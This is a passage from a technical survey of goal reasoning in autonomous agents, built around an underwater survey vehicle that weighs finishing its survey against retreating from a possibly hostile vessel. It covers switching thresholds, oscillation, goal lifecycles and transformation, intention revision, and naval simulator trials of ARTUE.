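An agent that miscounts the 24 units already spent can switch too late or too early. If it adds them to the value of continuing to avoid wasting them, its threshold becomes 0.22, and it will sometimes keep surveying when it should leave. If it subtracts the full 30 units from the value of continuing but not from the value of retreating, continuing is worth at most 60, compared with 64 for retreating, and the vehicle will abandon the survey even when p is zero.

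Past effort still matters indirectly, because it reduces the work that remains. Two strips take less time than ten, so a hostile vessel has less time to attack. Suppose that with a hostile vessel nearby, the vehicle would finish the last two strips with probability 0.8 and be lost with probability 0.1. Continuing would then be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 − 6 = 44 if the vessel is hostile, and 84 − 40p overall. The threshold rises to 0.5, so at p = 0.32 the vehicle should finish the survey.

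Past effort also provides information. After eight strips, the agent may have learned that the current is stronger than forecast and that each strip takes more energy than planned. It should then use the higher energy figure for the last two strips, even if that makes a nearly finished goal look worse.

### Listening before switching

The vehicle could also listen for longer before it decides. Suppose it could get a free reading that revealed with certainty whether the vessel was hostile. It would continue if the vessel was neutral, which is worth 60, and retreat if it was hostile, which is worth 40. At p = 0.32, the average is

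0.68 × 60 + 0.32 × 40 ≈ 53.6

Without the reading, the vehicle's best choice is to retreat, which is worth 40. The reading is therefore worth about 13.6, and the vehicle should listen first only if it loses less than that by listening, counting the danger of staying.

Information is worth most when the two goals are nearly tied. A perfectly reliable reading would be worth 18 when p is at the threshold of 0.1, but only 9 before any ping, when p is 0.05, and 3.8 after two pings, when p is 0.81.

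Real sonar is less reliable. With the error rates used earlier, a second listening period would produce another ping with probability 0.36, and the vehicle would then retreat. Otherwise p would fall back to 0.05, and continuing would be worth 50. The average value is 46.4, so listening again is worth 6.4, less than half as much as a certain reading. Suppose listening takes time and energy worth 1 unit. If a hostile vessel would have a 2% chance of destroying the vehicle during that period, the danger subtracts about 2 more units, and listening is still worthwhile. At 6%, the danger subtracts about 6, which brings the total to about 7, so the vehicle should retreat at once.

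*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about irreversible choices between two targets. Delaying the choice is optimal when noisy observations make the targets hard to tell apart and waiting carries little penalty. An agent's movements while it waits can affect what it learns and how hard each target will be to reach. The survey vehicle could therefore listen while following a course that keeps the safe point close.

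### The interruption theorem

Reinforcement learning provides a formal argument for switching whenever something better is available. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) studies agents that choose among options. An option is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop, such as "head for the next landmark and stop on arrival". Pursuing a goal until it is achieved is an option in this sense.

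Let Q(s, o) be the expected return from continuing with option o in state s and then choosing later options by the agent's usual policy. Let V(s) be the expected return from choosing a new option in s by that policy. The agent interrupts its option whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s)

By the theorem, interrupting in this way does not lower the expected return from any state. It raises the expected return from every state where the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption.

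An agent that interrupts its options behaves the same as one that always finishes them until the first state where Q is less than V. The first agent then makes a new choice and expects V, while the second carries on and expects Q. Interrupting once and then returning to the old behaviour is therefore an improvement. The same argument applies to every later interruption.

In one of their examples, an agent crosses a plane using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for a landmark. The best route that visits each chosen landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark as soon as that is better than continuing, so it cuts corners and arrives in 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425. In another example, one controller brings a moving mass to rest at position 1 and another brings it to rest at position 2. To reach position 2, an agent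 that runs each controller to completion has to stop the mass halfway and start it again, which takes over 200 steps. An agent that can interrupt the first controller takes 121. The improvement requires little extra computation, because the agent already has the values from planning.

The theorem assumes that the values are correct and that switching itself loses no value. If each switch loses an amount S, switching is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds S. If the values are wrong, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may leave a good option for a worse one.

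Sutton and colleagues analysed a single round of interruption, using values calculated for the uninterrupted behaviour. Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)*, showed that repeated rounds, with values recalculated each time, converge to the best behaviour the agent can obtain by changing when its options stop. But repeated interruption also shortens the options, which loses much of their benefit. A penalty for stopping early kept them longer. In a test where the agent decided when to restock a warehouse, larger penalties produced longer options but worse results.

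### Oscillation

The survey vehicle can keep switching between goals even if it applies the threshold of 0.1 correctly. Suppose its listening periods alternate between a ping and silence, so that p alternates between 0.32 and 0.05. The vehicle turns away, turns back, and turns away again, without surveying the region or reaching the safe point.

An agent can switch back and forth between options even when nothing outside it changes. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a robot on a grid with two equally long corridors to its destination. A rounding error, or the order in which the planner stores its options, can determine which corridor looks better. If the robot replans at every step, it may turn towards one corridor and then the other.

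The simplest remedy is for the agent to switch only when the rival goal's estimated value exceeds the current goal's by a set margin. Suppose an agent re-estimates each goal's value at every step, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.

| Margin | Switches per 100 steps when the goals are equally good | Average steps before the agent switches to a goal that is better by 12 |
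|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 7.8 |

A margin of 10 removes most pointless switches and adds little delay. Pursuing the wrong goal hardly matters when the two goals are nearly equal in value, so most of the loss comes from switching. The margin should be larger when there are many rivals, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. With ten equally good rivals, the one with the highest estimate will appear about 7.7 units better than it is.

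Another remedy is to use different thresholds for leaving a goal and returning to it, which engineers call hysteresis. The survey vehicle might retreat when p rises above 0.1 but resume only when it falls below 0.03. After a ping, one silent period would no longer be enough to bring it back, but two in a row would, because they reduce p to about 0.006. However, the vehicle would also stay away when p is 0.05, even though it estimates that continuing is then worth 10 more.

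*Eureka* (2026) shows that a pair of thresholds like this limits the number of times software can switch between general and specialised agents. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a gap between the thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches if the score that triggers them changes smoothly. For example, if the thresholds are 20 units apart and the score can change by at most 2 units a minute, switches must be at least 10 minutes apart. The survey vehicle has no such guarantee, because a single ping can raise p from 0.05 to 0.32 at once.

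Robots often combine several methods to avoid switching back and forth between goals. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a robotics tutorial, describes a controller that could alternate between two nearly equal subgoals and make little progress on either. Its designers added a margin, smoothed the control signal over time, and set separate thresholds for entering and leaving one of its modes. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, it succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts over a range of settings, so the exact values mattered little for that task.

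An agent can also keep each goal for a minimum time. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) describes the trade-off in a reasoning system that keeps each subgoal for a fixed number of steps. A short period lets the system adapt but prevents sustained work towards any one subgoal, while a long period may leave it pursuing an outdated one. A minimum time also applies no matter how much better a rival goal is, so for the survey vehicle, a ping should override it.

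### Penalties for switching

An agent can learn to resist switching if its designers subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it ends an option. Harb, Bacon and colleagues call this penalty a deliberation cost in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017). It acts as a margin, because the agent benefits from ending an option only when that option is worse than the alternatives by more than the penalty. The margin can compensate for errors in the estimated values.

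Harb and colleagues tested penalties of different sizes in four Atari games. Without a penalty, the agents soon learned to end every option after one step. In the version that counted only the immediate penalty, the agent scored 2,625 points in the game Hero with no penalty, 20,100 with a penalty of 0.02 and 13,490 with a penalty of 0.03. A penalty of 0.02 also scored higher than no penalty or 0.03 in the other three games. In a second version, which also counted future penalties, the best setting differed from game to game. The right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, so designers have to tune it for each task.

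Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed penalty with one that the agent learns from its own values:

penalty = max(0, Q(current option) − Q(best alternative))

The penalty is large when the current option is clearly better and zero when an alternative is at least as good. The test used a grid of four connected rooms, with ten training runs for each method. The table also includes a penalty that shrinks the longer an option has lasted.

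| Penalty | Steps to reach the destination | Switches | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 33.0 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Based on duration | 68.7 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Based on the value gap | 19.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The agent with the duration-based penalty switched least and took the longest route. The agents with no penalty or a small fixed penalty switched more often and took longer than the best agent.

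In a second test, the agent steered a ball past obstacles, and the researchers moved the target after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the agent reached the new target 52% of the time with the value-gap penalty, compared with 18% with a fixed penalty and 15% with the duration-based one. The standard deviations between runs were 27 to 38 percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

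The method depends on accurate values, as Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge, and the penalty can lag when the world changes. The penalty also shrinks to zero as two options approach a tie, which is where noisy estimates cause the most oscillation. Adding a small fixed margin might help, but the experiments did not include that combination.

### Choosing once, at every step, or after a fall in value

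Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, compared three rules for when an agent should choose a new goal. Their agents explore an environment without any assigned task. Each goal g is a situation to reach, and its score in state s is

score(g) = V(s, g) / n(g)

where n(g) estimates how often the agent has visited g, and V(s, g) is a measure of how reachable it is. If g is certain to be k steps away, V is 0.99ᵏ. A goal 50 steps away that the agent has visited 10 times scores 0.605 / 10 = 0.061. One that is 10 steps away, with 20 visits, scores 0.904 / 20 = 0.045, so the agent picks the more distant goal.

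The researchers tested these rules:

- Once per episode: the agent chooses a goal at the start and keeps it. If it reaches the goal early, it acts randomly for the rest of the episode.
- At every step: the agent draws a new sample of candidates and switches if any of them scores higher than its current goal.
- After a fall in value: the agent keeps its goal until it reaches it, or until V for that goal drops below its level when the agent chose it.

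The third rule relies on a goal's V rising as the agent gets closer to it. Each step towards a goal multiplies its V by 1/0.99, and the same step can't raise the V of any other goal by a larger factor. So if the world is predictable, the values are correct and the visit counts don't change, the chosen goal stays the best one until the agent reaches it. A fall in its V means that either the original estimate was too high or an accident has put the goal further away.

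The comparison covered 13 environments, including grid worlds, mazes and a robot arm, with 20 runs of each rule in each environment. Coverage is the fraction of possible goals that the agent visited, and evenness measures how uniformly it spread its visits. Both range from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over all of training for the middle half of the runs.

| When the agent chooses a new goal | Coverage | Evenness |
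|---|---|---|
| After a fall in value | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| At every step | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| Once per episode | 0.825 | 0.882 |

The differences are modest but not negligible. The best rule's coverage is 0.035 higher than the worst rule's, and the worst rule's is 0.038 higher than the best earlier method's. However, the agents differed in more than timing. Those that chose once per episode compared 2,500 candidates each time and had a phase of random action, while the others compared 256 and had no such phase.

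Results from individual environments show the faults of each rule more clearly. In one grid world, the agent can accidentally enter a room it cannot leave. If it has chosen its goal for the whole episode, it then keeps pursuing a goal it can no longer reach. In a maze with a four-legged robot, coverage was 0.33 with one choice per episode and 0.57 with either of the other rules. But in a small maze where most goals were close, choosing once gave the highest coverage (0.99) and choosing at every step gave the lowest (0.86).

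Agents that could switch at every step never stopped switching, because each new sample might contain a goal with a higher score. With the third rule, agents almost stopped switching in most environments as they learned more accurate values.

For the survey vehicle, the third rule would work after a ping, because the value of continuing falls from 50 to about −4. But the rule monitors only the current goal, so the vehicle would miss a valuable new opportunity that left the survey's value unchanged. The rule also ignores losses that leave the goal's value above its starting level. If the survey's value rises from 50 to 80 as the vehicle completes strips and then falls to 60, the vehicle won't look for anything better.

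### Signs of switching too often or too rarely

Engineers can detect both faults from a log of goals, estimated values and progress. Howard proposes several measures that a robot can compute as it runs, including how often its first step alternates, how often it replans, how much the beginning of each new plan differs from that of the last, and how much progress it makes per step.

| Sign in the log | Fault | What to adjust |
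|---|---|---|
| The agent returns to a goal soon after leaving it, without new evidence | Switches too often | Add a margin or average the estimates over time |
| It keeps rewriting the start of its plan and makes little progress | Switches too often | Set a short minimum time for each goal |
| A rival looks clearly better for a long time before the agent switches | Switches too rarely | Reduce the margin or the minimum time |
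| The agent keeps a goal whose value has fallen sharply | Switches too rarely | Make a fall in value trigger reconsideration |

The number of switches is not enough to identify a fault. In the four-room test, the best agent switched five times as often as the one that took the longest route. The estimated values are also worth checking before changing a margin. If the better goal never had the higher estimate in the log, the fault is in the valuation, and a different margin may only hide it.

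A margin that works well for switching in one direction may be dangerous in the other. If the survey vehicle retreated only when retreat was better by 20, its threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and it would stay near vessels it should avoid. The designers can leave that threshold at 0.1 and require stronger evidence only for returning to the survey, where being too cautious wastes time but doesn't lose the vehicle.

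## Suspending, altering or abandoning a goal

A survey vehicle that decides to retreat before finishing its survey can keep the survey goal for later, replace it with a smaller one or give it up. This choice determines what the vehicle has to store, clean up and check.

### The goal lifecycle

A goal lifecycle describes the stages a goal passes through, from creation to completion or abandonment. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) proposed the lifecycle that Aha's group later used. The agent keeps a record of each goal's constraints, the possible ways of achieving it, the way the agent has chosen, and the goal's current stage. The paper calls a way of achieving a goal an "expansion" because it need not be a plan and could be a simple rule or a change of settings in the motion controller.

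| Step | What the agent does | Survey vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Formulate | Creates the record and its first constraints | "Survey the region by 18:00" |
| Select | Decides to pursue the goal, after checking prerequisites and resources | Chooses the survey over other goals |
| Expand | Generates ways to achieve it, with expectations for each | Plans north–south strips and east–west strips |
| Commit | Picks one of them | Picks north–south |
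| Dispatch | Starts carrying it out and sets criteria for judging progress | Begins strip 1 |
| Evaluate | Judges whether an event affects the goal | Considers a current that is slowing it down |

A newly formulated goal leaves open every way of achieving it, and each step up to dispatch narrows these options until only one remains. When something goes wrong, the agent can return to an earlier stage, but the further back it goes, the more work it discards. The vehicle can keep moving during evaluation, while it chooses a response.

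| Response | What changes | If a current slows the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing | It carries on with the strip |
| Adjust | The agent's model of the world | It corrects its estimate of the current |
| Repair | Part of the plan | It allows more time for each strip |
| Re-expand | The whole plan | It plans new strips parallel to the current |
| Defer | When the agent pursues the goal | It waits for the tide to turn |
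| Reformulate | The goal | It surveys only the sheltered half |
| Drop | The agent's set of goals | It deletes the survey |

Adjusting the model may not be enough. In an example from Roberts and colleagues, a current pushes a robot out of its preferred corridor. The goal reasoner can widen the corridor in its own model and ignore later drift, but the motion controller keeps the old limits unless the reasoner sends it the new ones.

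An ordinary replanning agent uses only some of these responses. Roberts and colleagues give the example of Cashmore and colleagues' underwater system, which updates its model and replans for a fixed set of goals. Goal reasoning adds the responses in the last three rows of the table.

To choose a response, the agent consults a table that lists each of its goals with the goal's priority, stage and "inertia", or resistance to change. Inertia depends partly on how many times the goal has changed stage and on the resources committed to it. Those resources shouldn't include battery charge the agent has already used, because that is a sunk cost.

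### Stopping cleanly and starting again

Roberts and colleagues note that Harland, Thangarajah and colleagues developed a similar lifecycle for belief-desire-intention agents. They gave it an operational semantics, a set of exact rules for how each step changes the agent's state, and demonstrated it on a Mars rover scenario. Any rules for suspending or aborting a goal must specify what the agent cleans up when it stops and what it checks before it resumes.

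Suppose the survey vehicle tows a sonar on a cable and has placed a beacon at one corner of the region to help it navigate. To suspend the survey, it should reel in the sonar and record where its last good measurement ended, but leave the beacon for later. If it abandons the survey, it should also report the beacon's position or collect it, and release any battery charge it had reserved.

Clean-up can conflict with the new goal. After a ping, the vehicle may have to reel in the sonar before it can retreat at full speed, but collecting the beacon would keep it in danger. One solution is to treat each clean-up task as a goal with its own value and cost, so the vehicle can put off collecting the beacon or leave it behind.

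Before it resumes the survey, the vehicle should check four things.

1. Has the reason for stopping gone? In the Chesapeake Bay trial, the vehicle took the end of the pinging as its sign. That inference works only within hearing range. If the safe point is too far away to hear a ping, silence is equally likely whether or not the vessel has left, and the probability that it is still there stays at 0.32.
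2. Can the vehicle still finish? Suppose it stopped after eight of ten strips with 12 units of battery charge. Two more strips need 6 units and the trip to the launch point needs 4, so it had 2 to spare. If retreating and coming back uses 5, it has 7 left, which is enough for one strip but not for two.
3. Is the finished work still valid? If the hostile vessel could have laid mines, the first eight strips no longer show that their part of the region is clear.
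4. Is the goal still the best one available? Another goal may have become more valuable during the wait.

The old plan will usually need changes as well, since it starts from where the vehicle stopped. The vehicle should make the second check before it leaves the safe point, because a wasted trip back would use much of its remaining charge.

### Tracking a goal with one number

GRIM (Goal Reasoning with Information Measures), which Johnson and colleagues described in 2016, implements the lifecycle. According to Aha, it controls two simulated vehicles that must search an airport and two office buildings for an important person and establish communications after a natural disaster. GRIM tracks each search by its remaining uncertainty, which it approximates by the length of the search path not yet covered.

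When GRIM formulates a search goal, it limits how much uncertainty may remain at each time, up to a deadline. It then generates plans with one or two vehicles at normal or higher speed and predicts how quickly each would reduce the uncertainty. For the plan it chooses, it also sets a worst-case bound, the slowest progress it allows before intervening.

The same method would work for the survey vehicle, with the number of strips left as the uncertain quantity. Suppose the vehicle has 10 strips to survey and must finish within 300 minutes. It expects to take 20 minutes per strip, and the worst-case bound allows 25. After 100 minutes, it should have 5 strips left and must have no more than 6. If it has 6.5 left, it has averaged about 28.6 minutes per strip and at that rate will finish after about 286 minutes. It would still meet the deadline, but because it has crossed the bound, the agent looks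 for a remedy while there is still time.

When GRIM predicts that progress will violate a constraint, it evaluates the goal. If the search is complete, GRIM marks the goal as completed and drops it. If the search has violated the goal's own constraints, such as the deadline, GRIM marks the goal as failed and drops it. If progress has violated only the worst-case bound, GRIM tries to resolve the problem by repairing the plan or generating new ones.

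Johnson and colleagues tested these resolve strategies with an ablation study, which disables parts of a system to find out what they contribute. Aha reports that the strategies improved performance and allowed GRIM to complete more goals in uncertain and changing conditions, but doesn't give figures for the improvement.

GRIM's measure is also rough, as Aha acknowledges. The area the sensors have covered would be more accurate than the length of the path, and GRIM should account for how likely the missing person is to be in each building. GRIM's agents handle only one goal record at a time and may discard the goals they don't select immediately, so they can't yet manage a list of suspended goals.

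### Replacing a goal with a similar one

An agent that can't achieve its goal may be able to replace it with a similar one that it can achieve, which is a form of goal transformation. MIDCA, an agent architecture from Cox's group, can do this. A MIDCA agent observes the world, chooses goals, plans and acts in a lower cycle, and monitors that cycle's reasoning in an upper one.

In the main example, the agent must build a tower of four blocks joined with mortar. It needs three joints but has only one piece of mortar, so its planner finds no plan. The upper cycle detects the empty plan and adopts its own goal of giving the lower cycle an achievable goal. It then looks up "joined with mortar" in a hierarchy of relations, finds the more general relation "on top of", and uses that for two of the joints. The planner can now build the tower.

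An agent earns one point for each block in a finished tower and one for each mortar joint. The original tower would have been worth 7 points and the transformed one is worth 5, but an agent that kept to the original goal would earn nothing.

MIDCA's developers compared agents with and without goal transformation in 260 runs, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. The agents performed equally well when there was enough mortar. When mortar was scarce, the agent that could transform its goals scored higher, and the other agent's score fell to zero in the hardest cases. The scoring favoured transformation because it gave credit for a weaker tower only if the agent had changed its goal, which the second agent could not do. The developers also supplied the hierarchy that identified the weaker goal.

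Another option would be to write the alternative into the planner, which would then choose the weaker joint whenever mortar ran out. This avoids a failed attempt at planning but ties the knowledge to one planner. The upper cycle lets the agent use any planner and reason explicitly about the change, but it requires more computation.

Other transformations lower a number in the goal (for example, from surveying ten strips to surveying eight) or remove one of several goals. Aha notes that researchers have paid little attention to how an agent could learn when to transform a goal and which transformation to use.

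### Searching for alternatives

A hierarchy or a list of soft goals limits the agent to alternatives that someone has specified. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, survey methods that change some part of a planning problem and work out what would follow. They describe a method of their own from 2023 that searches for new goals during a mission without a list of candidates. It considers three things, which a designer can combine into a score to minimise:

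score(g′) = w₁ × distance(g, g′) + w₂ × mismatch(g′, past actions) + w₃ × cost(g′)

Here g is the original goal, g′ is a possible replacement, and each w is a weight. Mismatch measures how poorly the agent's past actions fit g′, and cost is the cost of the plan for achieving it.

In their example, a truck has to deliver two packages but uses more fuel than expected. It could deliver one of them or, as a compromise, unload both at another location it can still reach. Which is closer to the original goal depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose the compromise location is one road away from each destination, while delivering only one package would leave the other five roads from its destination. Delivering one package is then closer when measured by missed deliveries (one rather than two), but the compromise is closer when measured by the roads left to travel (two rather than five).

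The second term is harder to justify. Past actions affect what the agent can still achieve, but the cost of a plan from the current state already accounts for that. Counting past actions again could favour a goal merely because the agent has worked towards something like it. The term makes more sense if other people or vehicles have planned around what the agent has been doing.

Similarity is also an unreliable guide to value. If ships can pass only when a whole lane is free of mines, clearing 90% of the lane may be worth nothing, even though it is very similar to the original goal. The agent should therefore estimate the utility of each alternative goal before adopting it.

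Pozanco and colleagues, in their 2026 survey and position paper, which reports no experiments, find that planners still lack a systematic way to compare different kinds of change, such as altering the goal and adding a new action.

### Which other goals have to change

Changing one goal can make others pointless or impossible. The photograph of the wreck was worth taking only because the survey passed close by, so a vehicle that drops the survey should drop the photograph too.

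*Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem for agents whose actions have uncertain results. An agent's beliefs describe its environment, and its intentions describe what it will bring about. The two are coherent if, in some environment that fits the beliefs, the agent can fulfil all its intentions with probability greater than a threshold θ.

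In one example, Theo has $5 and intends to go to a concert. If Theo goes to the ticket office, the chance of getting a $5 ticket is at least 90%. If Theo stays at home, the chance of receiving a free ticket is at most 1%. Theo then decides to buy a $5 drink as well. Both intentions can succeed only if a free ticket arrives, so they are coherent when the threshold θ is 0 but not when it is 0.05. With θ at 0.05, Theo has to give up the concert to keep the intention to buy the drink.

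The main rules, or postulates, for revising intentions are:

- The revised intentions include the new one.
- If the old and new intentions are coherent together, the agent keeps both.
- If the new intention is coherent with the agent's beliefs, so is the revised set.

Further postulates make the result independent of how someone words an intention and keep the change as small as possible. When beliefs and intentions both change, the agent revises its beliefs first, then revises its intentions based on the new beliefs. If Theo learns that the band has become famous and tickets are almost certainly sold out, he must drop his intention to attend, even though no new intention has replaced it.

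Some beliefs depend on intentions. Theo expects to have no money tomorrow because Theo intends to attend, and dropping that intention removes the expectation. The survey vehicle likewise has to withdraw any prediction that it will have a finished map by evening, along with any plans that rely on that prediction.

Motamed and colleagues also give a procedure for the revision. The agent needs a list of progressively weaker versions of its old intention, and it keeps the first one that is coherent with its new intention, which for the vehicle might be to wait at the safe point until 11:00.

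| Version of the survey goal | Chance of achieving it as well as waiting |
|---|---|
| Ten strips by noon | 0.1 |
| Ten strips by 18:00 | 0.7 |
| Eight strips by 18:00 | 0.9 |

With θ at 0.5, the vehicle postpones the survey but keeps all ten strips. With θ at 0.8, it postpones the survey and drops two of the strips.

The postulates contain no utilities, so a trivial new intention can displace an important old one, as Theo's drink displaces the concert. An agent should therefore decide whether a new goal is worth adopting before it applies the postulates. Motamed and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always check coherence, but their method may need memory that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas. A practical agent would need a simpler language for its goals.

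### Several changes at once

A single event can call for more than one operation on the agent's goals. In *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated underwater vehicle that searches 25 areas for a concentration of fish. Fish called remoras sometimes attach to the vehicle and halve its speed. The vehicle can formulate a goal to remove them by gliding backwards, or select another area to survey.

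Their agent identifies the goal it would select next and then checks whether the problem affects that goal. If it does, the agent deals with the problem. Otherwise it pursues the goal. For example, the agent removes a remora because it slows every survey, but if the route to one area is blocked, the agent goes to another area, which the blockage doesn't affect.

The researchers compared this rule with two fixed policies over 100 starting positions, with one concentration of fish in each run.

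| Policy | Runs that found the fish, with remoras and currents | Runs that found the fish, with blocked routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Always select another goal | 62 | 54 |
| Always respond to the problem | 67 | 65 |
| Check whether the problem affects the next goal | 84 | 79 |

The rule helped in both conditions, but it does not account for how much time is left. Kondrakunta and colleagues point out that removing a remora near the end of a mission may use up the time needed to survey one more area. The agent would still remove the remora under the rule as they state it.

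*Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022) adds resources and priorities to the decision and also lets the agent change a goal. If a problem has serious effects and the agent has enough resources, it formulates a goal in response. If the effects are minor, it compares the goals that selecting and changing would produce. It ranks goals that deal with a crisis first, then goals that preserve the agent, then the goals it received at the start. If both operations produce the same type of goal, it chooses the one that uses fewer resources.

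"Enough" means that the agent expects to achieve more than 85% of its goals. Otherwise, under an optional rule, it gives goals to another agent. This is little help to an underwater vehicle working alone, the kind of agent most likely to run short. In simulated marine surveys and building tasks, the new agent achieved more goals than either an agent that chose operations at random or one that ignored every problem. Both are weak baselines, and a comparison with the 2021 rule would have been more informative.

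### Common failures

A suspended goal may never become active again. The agent may wait for a condition that it can't observe from where it is, or keep finding something slightly more urgent to do. It can avoid this by storing the latest time at which it could restart and still finish, much like Norman and Long's alarms. If the vehicle must finish the survey by 18:00 and needs 30 minutes to travel and 40 minutes to work, that time is 16:50. At that point, it should resume the survey, reduce it or drop it, and record the reason.

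The opposite failure is to resume a goal with its old plan and expectations unchanged. The agent may then mistake changes that occurred during the wait for new problems. If the agent records the plan's assumptions when it suspends the goal, it has a short list to check when it returns.

Repeated transformation can also reduce a goal to almost nothing. If the vehicle cuts the survey area by a fifth whenever it runs into trouble, five cuts leave about a third of the original area, although each cut looks modest compared with the area that remained before it. In the extreme case, an agent can replace its goals with an empty set, which it achieves by doing nothing. The agent should measure every change against the goal it first received and report failure if the goal falls below a set minimum. For the survey, that minimum might be the smallest area that would still be useful to the operator.

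## Trials in simulators and on real vehicles

An agent that can drop or shrink its goals may achieve every goal left on its list and still be of little use to its operator. A fair test therefore needs a score that the agent doesn't set, such as one based on the area surveyed and whether the vehicle came back. *ADF-EA* (2026), which tests a system for supervising agents in simulated homes, counts a task as complete only when a separate evaluator confirms it. The testers first established, independently of the methods they were comparing, that each task was feasible. They then ran 43 tasks with and without a fault, and repeated the study with 31 new ones. This design tests whether an agent copes with trouble and whether its extra reasoning does any harm when nothing is wrong.

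### What to compare

The usual baseline is an agent that replans but keeps its original goal. The values and error rates used earlier are enough to predict the result for the survey vehicle. Suppose the vehicle listens for one period whenever it meets an unknown vessel. The baseline version continues the survey whatever it hears, and the other retreats if it hears a ping.

| Version | Average score, neutral vessel | Average score, hostile vessel | Overall, 5% hostile | Overall, 50% hostile |
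|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the survey goal | 60 | −140 | 50 | −40 |
| Retreats after a ping | 58 | 22 | 56.2 | 40 |

The second version does slightly worse with neutral vessels, because it sometimes retreats from a false ping, but far better with hostile ones. Its overall advantage is 6.2 points if 5% of vessels are hostile and 80 points if half are. Designers who want to see their agent respond tend to write scenarios that call for a response, and this alone can make goal reasoning look many times more valuable than it would be on an ordinary mission. Testers can avoid the problem by reporting results for neutral and hostile encounters separately and weighting them by how often each occurs in practice.

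The realistic mix also requires many trials, because the average depends mostly on a few lost vehicles. Testers would need about 1,200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6.2-point advantage at the usual 5% significance level. They could reduce this to about 700 by running equal numbers of hostile and neutral encounters and weighting the results afterwards.

Trials should also include some events that the designers did not prepare for. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The robot uses overheard remarks such as "Enemy sniper" to infer what has happened and what its teammates are trying to do, then chooses its own goal to fit theirs. It interprets the remarks with a small hand-written grammar that covers the mission and the dangers its designers expected.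 The paper demonstrates the robot's software in one scenario. Someone other than the designers would have to write a scenario in which a soldier shouts about a danger missing from the grammar to test how the robot handles a real surprise.

Researchers who study open worlds test agents by making unexpected changes to the environment. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) presents HYDRA, a framework for agents that plan with an explicit model of their environment. A change often affects only a few parts of the model, and the agent has to update only those. The paper argues that such agents can therefore adapt after fewer observations than agents that learn without a model. But an agent can correct its model and still keep an unsuitable goal, so a test of goal reasoning also has to score the choice of goal.

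### ARTUE in a naval simulator

The main tests of ARTUE, the first goal-driven autonomy agent, took place in the TAO Sandbox, the Navy training simulator later used for its trainable successor, T-ARTUE. *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009) reports that the University of Southern California developed the simulator and that a Navy school had used it in a course for officers since 2008. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sends a helicopter to identify a ship. The planner uses the ship's present speed and course to predict where it will be, and sends the helicopter there. The ship then turns round, so the helicopter finds nothing when it arrives.

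The designers had built the simulator for people, so the researchers first had to write an interface that let an agent observe the world and give orders. The simulated opponents were also quite simple. They usually followed preset paths until a ship the trainee controlled came within range, and then might fire a torpedo.

ARTUE has a separate component for each step of goal-driven autonomy. It uses a truth maintenance system, which records which conclusions depend on which assumptions, to generate explanations. Hand-written principles supply the goals and their priorities. The SHOP2 planner then breaks the chosen goal's task into smaller tasks until it reaches actions the agent can carry out.

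McKenney and Ruml summarise the three scenarios:

| Scenario | Initial goal | Complication | Further goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Identify nearby ships | A hidden submarine attacks | Identify and destroy the submarine |
| Iceberg | Transport cargo | A severe storm arises and another ship sinks | Seek shelter and rescue survivors |
| SubHunt | Find and destroy a submarine | The submarine lays mines | Sweep the mines |

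*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) reported that the agent ARTUE performed well and that every component was necessary. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) added a second simulator and compared ARTUE with two agents that kept their initial goals. One planned once in advance, and the other made a new plan after each discrepancy. ARTUE outperformed both agents in scenarios that required reasoning about unobserved objects and facts, and in scenarios that offered opportunities outside the current mission.

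The second simulator was Battle of Survival, the strategy game on which Paredes and Ruml modelled Harvester World. The tests included scenarios with undiscovered resources and blocked paths, and one in which an enemy at an unknown position threatens a unit. This last scenario is the hardest for an agent that only replans, because the agent does not learn of the danger until the enemy attacks, when it is too late to deploy defenders.

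In Scouting, the agent earned a reward for destroying the submarine, but a fixed-goal replanner that only has to identify ships has no reason to look for one. The result shows that an agent does better if it can pursue everything that earns points, but not whether a planner that had the full scoring rule from the start, like McKenney and Ruml's own, would do as well as the goal-reasoning agent.

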